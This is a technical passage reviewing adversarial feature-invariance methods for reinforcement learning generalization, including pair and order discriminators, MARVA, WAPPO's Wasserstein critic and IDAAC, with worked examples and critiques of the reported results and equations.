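The discriminator has nothing to learn from a single environment, and adding environments helps only if they differ in what the features should ignore. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues prove this with a task-irrelevant variable that has the same value in every training environment. Features that include the variable work as well in training as features that leave it out, but they can fail when a test environment changes it. For instance, if all four of DARL's training backgrounds had the same brightness, its discriminator could not use brightness to tell them apart, so the adversarial penalty would not push the encoder to ignore it.

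### Do these two observations come from the same level?

A classifier for 200 levels needs 200 outputs and has little data to learn each level from. A batch of 2,048 frames contains about ten from each level, and frames from the same episode tend to look alike. The outputs are also tied to particular levels, so a designer who adds a level has to add an output and train it from scratch. Size is less of a problem, since DARL's discriminator would grow only from 5,504 parameters to 25,300.

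*Adversarial Discriminative Feature Separation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by giving the discriminator two observations and training it to predict whether they come from the same level. The discriminator needs only one output for any number of levels, and the only label it needs is whether the two observations' level seeds match. The policy's encoder is trained to make this prediction fail.

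Liu and colleagues' claim that earlier adversarial methods could learn invariant features only across two levels holds for methods that compare one source with one target, but not for DARL, whose classifier already handled four backgrounds. The advantage of using pairs is that the discriminator does not grow with the number of levels.

The earlier red-or-green feature also shows what the pair discriminator can detect. If level A produces red 80% of the time and level B 40%, two frames from level A have the same colour with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and two frames from level B with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. The average for same-level pairs is 0.60. One frame from each level gives the same colour with probability 0.8 · 0.4 + 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.44, so matching colours are evidence of a shared level. If the encoder changes so that both levels produce red 60% of the time, the probability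 is 0.52 for every pair, and the discriminator can do no better than chance.

This equivalence holds in general. Let f be any function of the features, and let a be its average value in a given level. If same-level pairs have the same distribution as different-level pairs, the average of a² over levels must equal the average product of the a values from two different levels. That is possible only if a is the same in every level. So if no discriminator can tell the two kinds of pairs apart, the features have the same distribution in every level (marginal alignment), which is also the goal of a penalty based on a 200-way classifier.

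The pair discriminator gives a weaker signal during training, however. In the first version of the example, a discriminator that sees one frame and guesses A for red and B for green is right 70% of the time, while the best pair discriminator is right only 58% of the time on an equal mix of same-level and different-level pairs. The mix also matters, because if the designer draws pairs at random from 200 equally common levels, only one pair in 200 matches, and a discriminator that always answers "different" is right 99.5% of the time without learning anything.

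Liu and colleagues' method, ADFS, also divides the features into level-invariant and level-discriminative parts. The discriminative part is meant to correct the direction of the discriminator's training. Like the second encoder of Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, it can hold information about the level separately from the invariant features.

Features that identify a level should be similar within that level and different between levels. In their abstract, Liu and colleagues say they train the discriminative part of ADFS the opposite way, reducing similarity within levels and increasing it between them. They may have meant distance rather than similarity.

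The ADFS paper describes the method as "quite competitive" with the best existing methods on Procgen, which is a weaker claim than outperforming them. *Environment Agnostic Representation for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly divides features into environment-agnostic and environment-specific ones, but it creates its environments by altering the image, for example with a random box or a change of colours. Two versions of an image therefore show the same situation, which is rarely true of two frames from different levels.

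### A reversed gradient in an agent that masks its input

Later work has combined the domain classifier with other ways of ignoring the background. Schenkel and Ramos (2025), in *MARVA*, started from MaDi, an agent with a small network that masks distracting pixels before the image reaches the encoder. MaDi trains this network only on the critic's loss. Schenkel and Ramos reasoned that the reward signal might be too sparse to remove every trace of the domain, so they added two losses:

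- A discriminator predicts the domain of each observation from the features, and a reversed gradient trains the encoder against it.
- A contrastive loss pulls together the features of an original image and an altered copy, after masking, and pushes them away from the features of other images in the batch.

The paper does not specify which domains the discriminator must separate during training. The most likely candidates are the original and altered images, in which case there would be only two domains and the images could be labeled automatically.

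The table gives their returns on the walker task after 500,000 steps, over three seeds. One version also uses DropBlock, which randomly removes patches of the encoder's feature maps during training. The MaDi scores come from the original paper, though Schenkel and Ramos reran MaDi and got consistent results.

| Agent | Easy video | Hard video | Video, colour and camera changes |
|---|---|---|---|
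| MaDi | 895 ± 24 | 504 ± 33 | 570 ± 49 |
| MARVA | 872 ± 36 | 550 ± 120 | 586 ± 80 |
| MARVA with DropBlock | 844 ± 77 | 599 ± 145 | 622 ± 49 |

Schenkel and Ramos conclude that MARVA is more robust in the two harder settings. Its averages are higher in both, but without DropBlock the gains are 46 and 16 points, well within the spread between seeds. DropBlock accounts for about half of the larger gain on hard videos and most of the gain in the last column. The discriminator's contribution is unknown because the full-length runs always included the contrastive loss. Schenkel and Ramos tested the two losses separately for only 20,000 steps, to check that training was stable. These results suggest that MARVA performs about as well as MaDi on this one task.

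### Adversaries that need no domain labels

The discriminator can also learn from differences that the designer creates. *Self-Predictive Dynamics for Generalization of Vision-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses two altered copies of every image, one changed weakly and one strongly. The discriminator D gives each copy's features a score and learns to score the weak copy higher, while the encoder learns to reverse the order. With z_w and z_s for the two sets of features, the losses are

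discriminator: −ln sigmoid( D(z_w) − D(z_s) )

encoder: −ln sigmoid( D(z_s) − D(z_w) )

If the weak copy scores 2 and the strong copy 0, the discriminator's loss is 0.127 and the encoder's is 2.127. When the scores are equal, both losses are 0.693. The discriminator always has two classes, however many levels the agent trains on. But the penalty removes only what the alterations change, such as colour, texture and small shifts in position. Both copies show the same maze, so the encoder can keep information about the walls. The agent needs this information, but can also still use it to recognize a training level by its layout.

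Another group of methods has no discriminator. Its adversary tries to change the agent's action, and the agent learns to resist. Lee and colleagues use a generator that alters the encoder's feature maps, the grids of numbers its filters produce. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of each map carry much of the image's colour and texture. The generator replaces them with new values β and γ:

z_new = γ · (z − μ)/σ + β

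The actor trains to choose the same actions from z_new as from z, while the generator trains to make those choices differ. The features can still contain information about the level's style, as long as the actor does not respond to it. A domain classifier is stricter because it penalizes that information even if the actor ignores it.

In the same Procgen experiments, the style-agnostic agent had the best average rank of eight methods, at 2.9, against 4.5 for DARL and 4.9 for PPO. It scored highest in only two of the eight games and took about twice as long to train as PPO. In StarPilot, the adversarial term raised the score from 27.4 to 28.9, with a spread of 4.6 between runs. Adding random patches of colour to the images raised it further, to 33.7. On four control tasks, the agent scored slightly below plain SAC when there were no distractions and above it in six of eight settings with distractions.

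In *Adversarial Style Transfer for Robust Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Rahman and Xue apply the same idea to the image itself. Their generator restyles the image to change the agent's action. They report that in many of the 16 Procgen games, their agent gets better test scores than both PPO and an agent trained on altered images. The method needs no labels from the designer, but it groups the training images into domains by clustering. Xie and Zhang (2025) object in *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the designer often chooses the number of clusters by trial and error.

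Their alternative uses two agents, each with its own encoder and policy. Agent 1 passes its observations through both encoders, which produce different features for the same image. It then adjusts both encoders and its own policy. The aim is for its own actions to stay the same whichever features it receives, and for agent 2's actions to change as much as possible. Agent 2 does the same in return. The added loss for agent 1 is

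D_own − D_other

where each D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actions a policy chooses from one encoder's features and from the other's. Neither agent needs to know which level it is in.

Xie and Zhang trained on 500 levels in each of eight hard-mode Procgen games, for 50 million steps with three seeds. The average score on the full range of levels was 2.87 for PPO and about 5.5 for each of the paired agents. BigFish and FruitBot account for about 70% of this gain. In CaveFlyer, both paired agents did worse than PPO. The scores are averages over the whole training run, so they reflect how quickly an agent learned as well as how well it generalized at the end. Each paired agent's encoder also learned from the data the other agent collected, so the adversarial loss may not explain the whole gain.

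## Replacing the classifier with a Wasserstein critic

When a discriminator identifies domains almost perfectly, the reversed cross-entropy gives the encoder almost no gradient. Roy and Konidaris avoid this problem by replacing the classifier with a network that estimates how far apart the features from the two domains are. Their method, Wasserstein Adversarial PPO (WAPPO), trains an agent with rewards in one source domain and prepares it for one target domain using images but no rewards from that domain.

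### The cost of moving one distribution onto another

Think of a feature distribution as a heap of sand with a total mass of one. Moving a mass m over a distance r costs m · r. The Wasserstein-1 distance between two distributions P and Q is the lowest total cost of reshaping one heap into the other:

W(P, Q) = min over γ of E[ ‖x − y‖ ], with (x, y) drawn from γ

Here γ is a transport plan, which specifies how much mass goes from each point x to each point y. It must use up exactly the mass in P and deliver exactly the mass in Q.

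In the earlier red-or-green example, domain 1 produced red 80% of the time and domain 0 produced it 40% of the time. If green has the value 0 and red the value 1, turning domain 1's distribution into domain 0's requires moving at least 0.4 of the mass from red to green, over a distance of 1, so W = 0.4.

With many features, searching through all transport plans takes too much computation. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, therefore used an equivalent expression, the dual form:

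W(P, Q) = max over f of ( E[f(x)] for x from P − E[f(y)] for y from Q )

The function f gives every point a score. It must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖ for every pair of points, so its slope never exceeds 1. For any transport plan, the difference between the two average scores equals the average of f(x) − f(y) over the plan, which cannot exceed the average distance the plan moves mass. The difference is therefore at most the smallest average distance of any plan, and by the duality theorem the best f reaches this bound. In the red-or-green example, f(x) = x gives a difference of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Without the slope limit, f(x) = 10x would give 4, and there would be no maximum.

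Arjovsky and colleagues call f a critic. The Wasserstein critic is a separate network from the agent's own critic.

### Two parallel lines

Arjovsky and colleagues show why the choice of distance matters by comparing two distributions. One spreads its mass evenly along a vertical line of length 1, and the other is the same line shifted sideways by θ. Turning one into the other requires moving all the mass a distance of |θ|, so the Wasserstein distance W is |θ|. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which the encoder minimizes against an optimal domain classifier, is ln 2 whenever the lines do not overlap.

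| Gap between the lines | JSD | Wasserstein-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.693 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The paper's general formula for the JSD omits the two factors of ½ and would give 2 ln 2 here, but its example has the usual value of ln 2.)

If an encoder brings the lines from 1 apart to 0.001 apart, the JSD does not change, so its gradient is zero all the way. The Wasserstein distance falls steadily, with a slope of 1. A discriminator that is still learning gives some gradient, but this fades as the discriminator improves, whereas the Wasserstein critic's gradient becomes more reliable with more training. Arjovsky and colleagues trained both networks to the optimum on two bell-shaped distributions. The discriminator's output became flat over most of the space, while the critic's was close to a straight line.

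The example of two parallel lines may still apply to features from a real encoder. *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2017) considers two cases. If the features of each domain lie on thin surfaces within the feature space, the surfaces hardly overlap and the classifier's gradient vanishes. If the features fill the space, the gradient is still close to zero wherever one domain is much more common than the other. The flipped-label loss also restores the gradient in such regions, but the size of that gradient grows with the discriminator's weights. For D(z) = sigmoid(wz), the gradient is w · D(z), and w keeps growing during training if the domains are fully separable. The slope limit on f prevents this growth in the gradient.

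The Wasserstein distance, like the JSD, is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Minimizing either one therefore pushes the features toward marginal alignment, with the same main weakness. In the example by Zhao and colleagues, where the labels end up reversed, the Wasserstein distance is also zero.

Unlike the JSD, the Wasserstein distance depends on the scale of the features. If the encoder halves every feature, the distance halves, but the features contain as much information about the level as before. The agent's actor and critic can double their weights on those features, and the agent will behave the same. The encoder can therefore lower the penalty without removing any level information, so a drop in the Wasserstein distance is weaker evidence that this information is lost than a probe's failure to predict the level.

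### Limiting the slope of the Wasserstein critic

A neural network's slope can exceed 1, so Arjovsky and colleagues limit it by clipping the weights. After each update, they set any weight above 0.01 to 0.01 and any weight below −0.01 to −0.01. This keeps the slope below some constant K, so the network estimates K · W instead of W.

"Wasserstein GAN" calls weight clipping "a clearly terrible way" to enforce the Lipschitz constraint, but uses it because it is simple. If the clipping limit is high, the weights take a long time to reach it, which makes it harder to train the critic to its optimum. If the limit is low, the gradient can vanish in a critic with many layers.

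K is also hard to determine. Consider a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs whose weights all sit at the limit of 0.01. If the weights are all positive, the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by a factor of 5.12. If their signs are random, it shrinks a typical difference to about 23% of its length. Over eight such layers, these factors compound to about 470,000 and 0.000007. A trained network falls somewhere between, and K can change during training. The encoder's penalty is λ · K · W, so it can change with K even when λ is fixed.

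Shen and colleagues replaced clipping with a gradient penalty, which earlier work on GANs had proposed. They add

(‖∇f(z)‖ − 1)²

to the Wasserstein critic's loss, where ∇f(z) is the gradient of f at the feature z. They apply it at source features, at target features and at random points on straight lines between the two. This keeps the slope near 1 and K · W near W. The encoder's own update leaves the term out, since its purpose is to control f.

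Shen and colleagues reported better classification results on product reviews and images than earlier methods for learning domain-invariant features. They use one encoder for both domains, as WAPPO does. The "Wasserstein Confusion" loss, which Roy and Konidaris call novel, has the same form as the loss Shen and colleagues published three years earlier. Roy and Konidaris kept weight clipping to test the effect of the loss term alone, and suggested the gradient penalty for future work.

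### WAPPO, step by step

The agent's actor and critic each add a single layer to the shared encoder. The Wasserstein critic reads the same features through a stack of eight or nine layers of 512 units (the paper gives both numbers). Training repeats the following steps:

1. The agent plays in the source domain with its current policy and stores its observations, actions and rewards.
2. The program draws one batch of source observations and one batch of target observations. The target images come from a fixed buffer of 5,000, which contains no rewards. They are in no particular order, and none of them corresponds to a particular source image.
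3. Both batches pass through the encoder. The Wasserstein critic takes one step to raise its average score on source features minus its average score on target features, and the program clips its weights.
4. After five rounds of steps 2 and 3, the encoder, actor and critic take one step to lower L_PPO + λ · L_conf.

The PPO loss uses only source data. The confusion loss is the Wasserstein critic's current estimate of the distance:

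L_conf = average of f(E(x)) over source images − average of f(E(x)) over target images

The paper gives no value for λ. The Wasserstein critic is needed only during training, so the trained agent runs as fast as an ordinary PPO agent.

Suppose each feature is a single number, two source images have features 1.0 and 1.2, two target images have features 0.2 and 0.4, and f(z) = z. The estimated distance is 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8. The gradient of L_conf is +½ for each source feature and −½ for each target feature. With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the source features fall by 0.05 and the target features rise by 0.05, which reduces the distance to 0.7.

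In a Wasserstein GAN, only the generator's distribution would move, because training cannot change the real images, so the same step would reduce the distance only to 0.75. In WAPPO both distributions come out of the same encoder, and any change to its weights shifts both. The gradient therefore has two terms:

∇W = E[∇f(E(x))] over source images − E[∇f(E(x))] over target images

This lets the two domains' features converge on a representation that suits both, but it also lets the penalty disturb source features that the actor already relies on. Only the PPO loss counteracts that disturbance.

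In the 2020 preprint by Roy and Konidaris, this equation has the source distribution in both terms. As printed, the terms would cancel, and the encoder would get no gradient from the penalty. The line above the equation has the target distribution in the right place, and the 2021 conference version corrects the mistake.

A second error appears in both versions. In the pseudocode, the encoder minimizes the target score minus the source score, which is the reverse of L_conf. Because the Wasserstein critic learns to score source features higher, this would push the domains further apart, and the distance in the example would grow from 0.8 to 0.9. Shen and colleagues print the correct sign. Roy and Konidaris's plots show the two sets of features overlapping after training, so their code probably has the correct sign too. An implementation of WAPPO based on the pseudocode needs the sign reversed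 and the clipping step added, since the pseudocode also omits it.

### The methods it competed against

Roy and Konidaris compared WAPPO with plain PPO and with two earlier methods for visual transfer.

Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted an alternative to domain randomization, in which the agent trains on many random versions of the same environment. Their agent earns rewards in one version only. For each frame s that it visits, the program creates a copy φ(s) with different colours, and the loss includes

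λ · ‖z(s) − z(φ(s))‖²

The two images show the same state, so the encoder can bring this penalty to zero by ignoring colour. Slaoui and colleagues tested it on Cartpole with background colours drawn from either an eighth or half of all possible colours. Their agent learned about equally well in both cases. An agent trained directly on random backgrounds learned more slowly with the smaller set and reached a lower score with the larger one. In a car racing game with backgrounds of any colour, agents trained directly on random backgrounds failed to learn, while agents trained with the paired penalty drove well on a wide range of backgrounds.

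Roy and Konidaris used this penalty as a baseline under the name Robust Domain Randomization, but applied it to source and target images that showed different states. This changes what it does. For independently drawn features, the average squared distance is

‖mean of source − mean of target‖² + variance of source + variance of target

Suppose the encoder gives each image a single feature, which is 0 for half the images in each domain and 1 for the other half. The domains are aligned and the Wasserstein distance is zero, yet the unpaired penalty is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The encoder can remove this penalty only by giving every image the same feature, which would make the agent useless. Roy and Konidaris acknowledge that without pairs the loss aligns images of different states. The comparison therefore shows that the loss is unsuitable without pairs, which are usually unavailable for a real target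 domain, but not how WAPPO compares with the method that Slaoui and colleagues designed, which can be used in any simulator that can recolour a frame.

The other baseline changes the agent's input without changing the agent. *VR-Goggles for Robots* (Zhang, Tai and colleagues, 2018) trains a network to translate each camera image into the style of the simulator where the agent learned its task. The method uses two generators, one for each direction, and a discriminator for each style. An image translated to the other style and back must match the original, so training needs no matching pairs of images from the two styles.

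The method also uses a shift loss to keep successive frames consistent. An image network that shrinks its input by a factor of K handles a shift of K pixels consistently, but a shift of one pixel can change its output a lot. The shift loss penalizes any difference between the translation of a shifted image and the shifted translation of the original, for shifts of 1 to K − 1 pixels.

For each new place, Zhang, Tai and colleagues collect about 2,000 images and train another translator instead of retraining the agent. But the translator has to run at every time step, and the agent depends on its accuracy. Roy and Konidaris argue that the translator's reconstruction losses give more weight to large areas of the image, so it can neglect a player character that covers only a few pixels. No code was available, so Roy and Konidaris wrote their own version and trained it on 2,000 images from each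 domain.

### Cartpole and the altered Procgen games

In Visual Cartpole, WAPPO scored far higher in the target domain than PPO and the unpaired version of Robust Domain Randomization, but VR-Goggles scored higher still. Roy and Konidaris suggest that image translation is easy here because the cart and pole fill much of the image.

They also reduced the features to two dimensions and plotted their density. With PPO and Robust Domain Randomization, the target features were packed into a small part of the region that the source features covered. With WAPPO, the target features spread over that region at a similar density to the source features. This is consistent with WAPPO's higher score, although such a plot, like DARL's, can miss differences that remain between the two sets of features.

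For the main experiment, Roy and Konidaris altered all 16 Procgen games so that only the appearance depends on the domain, which makes each game a family of block MDPs. Each domain has a fixed set of colours and sprites, while the layout changes whenever the game restarts. In Maze, for example, the agent trains on many mazes in one visual style and then has to solve mazes in another.

Each trial used one source domain and one target domain, with five trials per game in easy mode and three in hard mode. The table compares WAPPO's return in the target domain with those of the other three methods.

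| Result for WAPPO | Easy mode | Hard mode |
|---|---|---|
| Highest return | 14 games | 12 games |
| Level with the best other method | CoinRun, Chaser | Plunder, Chaser, Leaper |
| Below PPO | None | Maze |

In easy CoinRun and Chaser, the methods tied because each scored about as well in the target domain as in the source domain, which left little for a penalty to improve. Roy and Konidaris give a similar explanation for hard Maze, where the domains look much alike and PPO is poor at planning routes. This explains why the penalty didn't help there, but not why the score was lower than PPO's. The penalty may lower scores even when the domains look alike, although three trials are too few to be sure.

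WAPPO was ahead in so many games that chance is unlikely to explain the overall result. But it also earned higher returns in the source domain, which Roy and Konidaris attribute to ignoring distracting details. Some of its lead in the target domain may therefore come from having learned the game better rather than from better transfer.

The experiments also do not show that the Wasserstein distance works better than a classifier, because no baseline agent used a domain classifier with a reversed gradient. Such an agent might have improved as much, since it would have seen the same target images and been trained toward the same alignment. The case for the Wasserstein critic in these games therefore rests on the example of the two lines and on experience with image generation.

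These results also can't be compared with DARL's weak scores on standard Procgen, because the two methods were tested on different problems. DARL's features had to hide which of 200 levels with different layouts the agent was in, and its training included no data from the test levels. WAPPO's features had to hide a difference between two visual styles, and its training included 5,000 images from the test domain. Roy and Konidaris's project page lists transfer to unseen domains, problems outside the block MDP model and physical robots as future work.

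### Which states are in the target buffer

The source and target domains in these experiments share the same possible states, but an agent may visit those states at different rates in each domain. The Wasserstein critic compares the images the agent sees in the source domain under its current policy with the images in the buffer. Any difference between the two sets raises the penalty, including a difference in how far into the game the images were collected.

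Neither version of the paper specifies which policy collected the 5,000 target images, and a random policy would fill the buffer with different states than a trained one. Suppose the encoder for a platform game like Ninja already ignores appearance completely, and a single feature describes the agent's progress from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal. A trained agent visits the whole route evenly in the source domain, so its average progress is 0.5. A random policy collecting the target images may reach only the first fifth of the route, with an average of 0.1. The Wasserstein distance is then 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, even though the features contain nothing about the visual style.

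The encoder can reduce this distance only by distorting its information about progress. It could map target-style frames of the first ledge to the features of a later ledge in the source style, and the agent would then jump at the wrong moment. It could also compress the route into a narrower range of features, which would make ledges harder to tell apart. The penalty would fall in both cases, but only the second problem would show up in the source return, because PPO receives no reward from the target domain.

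A buffer collected by an expert has the opposite problem. It contains frames from the whole route, while the source agent sees only the first ledge at the start of training. Because the buffer stays fixed as the policy changes, the two can match for at most part of training. The altered Procgen games probably reduce the mismatch, since each restart produces a new layout and even a weak policy sees varied scenes. The results suggest any mismatch was small enough for WAPPO to help in most games, but Roy and Konidaris did not vary the collecting policy to measure its effect.

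One remedy is to periodically run the current policy in the target domain and refill the buffer with its observations. This requires no rewards, but it does require access to the target domain throughout training. Roy and Konidaris argue that training on a real robot arm could damage it, whereas collecting images there is safe and predictable. That is true if the collecting policy is slow and cautious, but such a policy may never reach many of the states that a skilled agent visits. The same mismatch arises in methods that apply optimal transport to simulated and real robot images.

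## Hiding how far an episode has progressed

WAPPO can damage the features that track progress through a game, but only as a side effect of a mismatched target buffer. Raileanu and Fergus remove this information on purpose, because of what the critic has to predict. Their discriminator receives the features of two frames from one episode and predicts which came first, while the encoder learns to make the order unpredictable.

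### Why the critic needs facts that the actor does not

The two Ninja levels of 24 and 50 steps share the same best opening move but have different values. Raileanu and Fergus call this the policy-value asymmetry. It depends on partial observability, because the screen shows only part of a level and the objects in the opening frame don't show how far away the goal is. On a new level, the critic therefore cannot predict the value accurately, but an actor that has learned to handle bombs and ledges can still choose good actions.

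Garcin and colleagues give a cleaner example. An agent on an assembly line inspects parts one at a time, accepts or rejects each, and earns more for a correct decision. The number of parts varies by level. The best action depends only on whether the current part is defective, so the actor needs a single feature with two values. The critic also needs to know how many parts are left. If every correct decision earned 1 and the agent made no mistakes, the undiscounted value would be 10 with ten parts left and 2 with two left. Features made only for the critic would not be enough for the actor, because they give the value but do not show whether the part is defective. Accepting a defective part ends the episode, so an agent with only those features does best by rejecting everything.

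A shared encoder has to serve both the policy and the critic. To test whether this harms generalization, Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on six different numbers of levels, from 200 to 10,000. In most games, agents trained on more levels scored higher on unseen levels but had a larger critic error at the end of training. This fits the argument that sharing an encoder harms generalization but does not prove it, since the number of levels could explain both trends. More levels are harder to memorize, which could raise the critic's error, and they also teach the agent more about the game, which could raise its score.

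They also made a more specific measurement, recording the predicted values for the opening frames of the same 200 levels. These values varied less in agents trained on more levels. This suggests less memorization, because an agent that cannot tell levels apart should predict similar values for all of them. They showed the result for Climber, Jumper and Ninja because the effect is clearest there.

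### Training the actor on advantages

The first part of their solution is Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (DAAC), which gives the actor and the critic separate networks. Because Raileanu and Fergus expected the actor's own gradients to be too sparse to train an encoder, they added a second output to the actor's network. It predicts the advantage of the chosen action, with the loss

L_A = average of ( A_pred(s, a) − Â )²

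where Â is the advantage estimated from the rewards and the separate critic's predictions. The actor's network maximizes

J_DAAC = J_PPO + α_s · S − α_a · L_A

where J_PPO is PPO's clipped objective and S is the entropy of the policy, which rewards varied actions. On Procgen, α_s is 0.01 and α_a is 0.25.

The Ninja levels show why the advantage may be a safer target than the value. Suppose the agent stands still for one step, and this only delays the goal. In the black level, the goal then takes 25 steps instead of 24, and the expected return falls from 9.763 to 9.753, an advantage of −0.0098. In the blue level, the advantage is −0.0095. The levels' values differ by 0.25, but their advantages differ by less than 0.0003, so the background colour helps little in predicting the advantage. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that they lack a firm theoretical argument for why predicting advantages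 improves generalization.

Separate networks can also train at different rates. For each batch of 16,384 frames, DAAC makes one pass through the data for the actor and nine for the critic. The PPO baseline makes three passes for its shared network.

Raileanu and Fergus tested two variants of DAAC over five seeds. One kept the separate networks but trained the actor's encoder to predict values instead of advantages. The other added an advantage output to an ordinary shared network. DAAC scored higher than both in most games, with little difference in CaveFlyer and Maze, which suggests that separate networks and advantage prediction both helped. But when Garcin and colleagues added advantage prediction to the actor in three on-policy algorithms, performance did not noticeably change. Since separate encoders alone improved PPO in their experiments, the separation may account for more of DAAC's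 success than the advantage output.

### Which frame came first?

The second part is the adversarial penalty, which turns DAAC into Invariant Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (IDAAC). The discriminator D receives two feature vectors in a given order and outputs the probability that the first one came from the earlier frame. Both frames come from the same episode, so the only labels it needs are their step numbers. If frame i came before frame j, a suitable loss for the discriminator is

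L_D = −ln D(z_i, z_j) − ln( 1 − D(z_j, z_i) )

The first term is small when D gives a high probability to the correct order. The second is small when D gives a low probability to the reversed order. The encoder's loss is

L_E = −½ ln D(z_i, z_j) − ½ ln( 1 − D(z_i, z_j) )

which is the uniform-label loss with two classes, so its minimum is 0.693. The actor's network then maximizes

J_IDAAC = J_DAAC − λ · L_E

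The critic's network gets no penalty, so it remains free to count down the steps to the goal.

For example, suppose one feature records the share of the route completed, and its values in two frames are 0.2 and 0.7. If D(z_i, z_j) = sigmoid(4(z_j − z_i)), the discriminator gives the correct order a probability of 0.881, and L_E is 1.127. The gradient step moves the two values towards each other, and the gradient on each has a magnitude of 1.52 before multiplication by λ. At a learning rate of 0.1, one step shrinks the difference between them from 0.50 to 0.47 with λ = 0.1, but only to 0.4997 with λ = 0.001.

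The discriminator loss printed in the paper differs from the one above. Raileanu and Fergus give both terms the same ordered pair:

−ln D(z_i, z_j) − ln( 1 − D(z_i, z_j) )

This is exactly twice the encoder's loss, so both networks would minimize the same objective and training would not be adversarial. A discriminator that correctly output 0.9 would have a loss of 2.41, while one that always output 0.5 would have a loss of 1.39. The discriminator would therefore learn to ignore its input, and the encoder's gradient would vanish, leaving IDAAC equivalent to DAAC with an extra network that has no effect.

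The pseudocode has the same fault. The paper's text and diagram describe a discriminator that learns the order of the frames, so the actual code presumably uses correct labels. The Procgen scores cannot confirm this, because IDAAC's average is so close to DAAC's that IDAAC could have reached it with a discriminator that had no effect.

### How much the penalty adds to DAAC

IDAAC is DAAC plus the adversarial penalty, so comparing them isolates the penalty's effect. Raileanu and Fergus trained both on 200 levels of each easy-mode Procgen game, with ten seeds. On a scale where PPO scores 100, DAAC averaged 162.3 ± 6.2 on unseen levels and IDAAC averaged 163.7 ± 6.1. The difference of 1.4 is about half its standard error. DAAC alone therefore provides almost all of the 64% improvement over standard reinforcement learning on test levels that Raileanu and Fergus report for IDAAC in their conference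 slides.

These averages do not match the paper's scores for individual games. Dividing each game's mean by PPO's mean and averaging the 16 ratios gives 169.0 for DAAC and 176.2 for IDAAC, so the published averages must come from a different calculation. In the recalculated averages, the penalty adds 7.2 points, about three of them from Plunder. The table shows six of the 16 games.

| Game | DAAC, training levels | IDAAC, training levels | DAAC, unseen levels | IDAAC, unseen levels |
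|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plunder | 22.5 ± 2.8 | 24.6 ± 1.6 | 20.7 ± 3.3 | 23.3 ± 1.4 |
| Miner | 11.3 ± 0.9 | 11.5 ± 0.5 | 8.6 ± 0.9 | 9.5 ± 0.4 |
| Climber | 10.0 ± 0.3 | 10.2 ± 0.7 | 7.8 ± 0.2 | 8.3 ± 0.4 |
| Heist | 5.2 ± 0.7 | 4.5 ± 0.3 | 3.3 ± 0.2 | 3.5 ± 0.2 |
| Ninja | 8.8 ± 0.2 | 8.9 ± 0.3 | 6.8 ± 0.4 | 6.8 ± 0.4 |
| FruitBot | 29.7 ± 0.4 | 29.1 ± 0.7 | 28.6 ± 0.6 | 27.9 ± 0.5 |

In Miner, the return rose on unseen levels and almost stayed the same on training levels, which is the pattern the penalty should produce. In Plunder, both returns rose by more than two points, so the agent mostly learned the game better. FruitBot's loss and Miner's gain are about equally reliable, at nearly three standard errors each. In Ninja, the game used to motivate the method, the penalty did not change the average return on unseen levels.

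With the penalty, the return on unseen levels rose in twelve of the 16 games, fell in three and stayed the same in one. A split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time if the penalty had no effect, so this is some evidence of a small benefit. But Raileanu and Fergus tried six penalty weights, and the best of six will tend to look slightly better than DAAC even if none of them helps. The weight they chose for Procgen, 0.001, was also the smallest they tried, so the best value may be lower still.

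The weight may be larger for the DeepMind Control tasks, at 0.1, partly because of how their backgrounds change. Each episode's background is a video from a fixed list. If a video always starts at the same point, each of its frames also marks a time in the episode, and an order discriminator can detect that time information. Removing it does not hurt the agent, since the video is irrelevant to control. On three of these tasks, DAAC and IDAAC achieved higher returns on unseen videos than PPO and two other methods.

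### What an order discriminator cannot detect

A background that stays the same throughout an episode cannot be used to tell which of two frames came first. If 200 levels each had their own fixed colour, a feature that recorded the colour would identify every level perfectly. The order discriminator would do no better than chance with it, so the encoder could keep the colour without penalty. The table compares four features, assuming that ledges are equally common in every level and at every stage.

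| Feature | Identifies the level | Reveals the order |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed background colour | Yes | No |
| Background pattern that shifts as the ninja advances | Yes | Yes |
| Share of the route completed | No | Yes |
| Ledge directly ahead | No | No |

Features that hide the order of frames can still carry information about the number of steps left, contrary to what Raileanu and Fergus say. The black level takes 24 steps and the blue one 50, so the colour of the opening frame reveals how many steps remain. The penalty can remove information about progress within a level, but not a fixed clue to the level's length.

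Even within a level, features can keep some information about progress. No discriminator can beat chance if swapping the two frames leaves the distribution of feature pairs unchanged. A feature that records the distance from the middle of the episode meets this condition, because playing the episode backwards gives the same pairs in the opposite order. The encoder can therefore keep this feature without revealing which frame came first. In a 50-step level, for example, a frame ten steps from the middle has either 15 or 35 steps left. In their slides, Raileanu and Fergus say they aim for features that are invariant to the episode step. That describes the penalty better than the paper's claim that it makes features invariant to the level.

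Raileanu and Fergus modelled their discriminator on one from video prediction that hides nearly the opposite information. *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations from Video* (Denton and Birodkar, 2017) trains two encoders. One produces content features, which should stay constant through a video, and the other produces pose features, which should capture what changes. A decoder has to reconstruct a later frame from the content features of an earlier frame and the pose features of the later one. Another loss keeps the content features of nearby frames similar.

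Without another constraint, the pose features could contain everything. Denton and Birodkar therefore train a discriminator to predict whether two pose vectors come from the same video, and train the pose encoder to keep the discriminator's output near one half for pairs that do. A fixed black background would help the discriminator, because two black frames are more likely to come from the same video. Training therefore pushes the encoder to remove the background. The encoder can still keep the share of a route completed if that share varies in the same way in every video. This discriminator is therefore much closer to Liu and colleagues' same-level discriminator than to IDAAC's.

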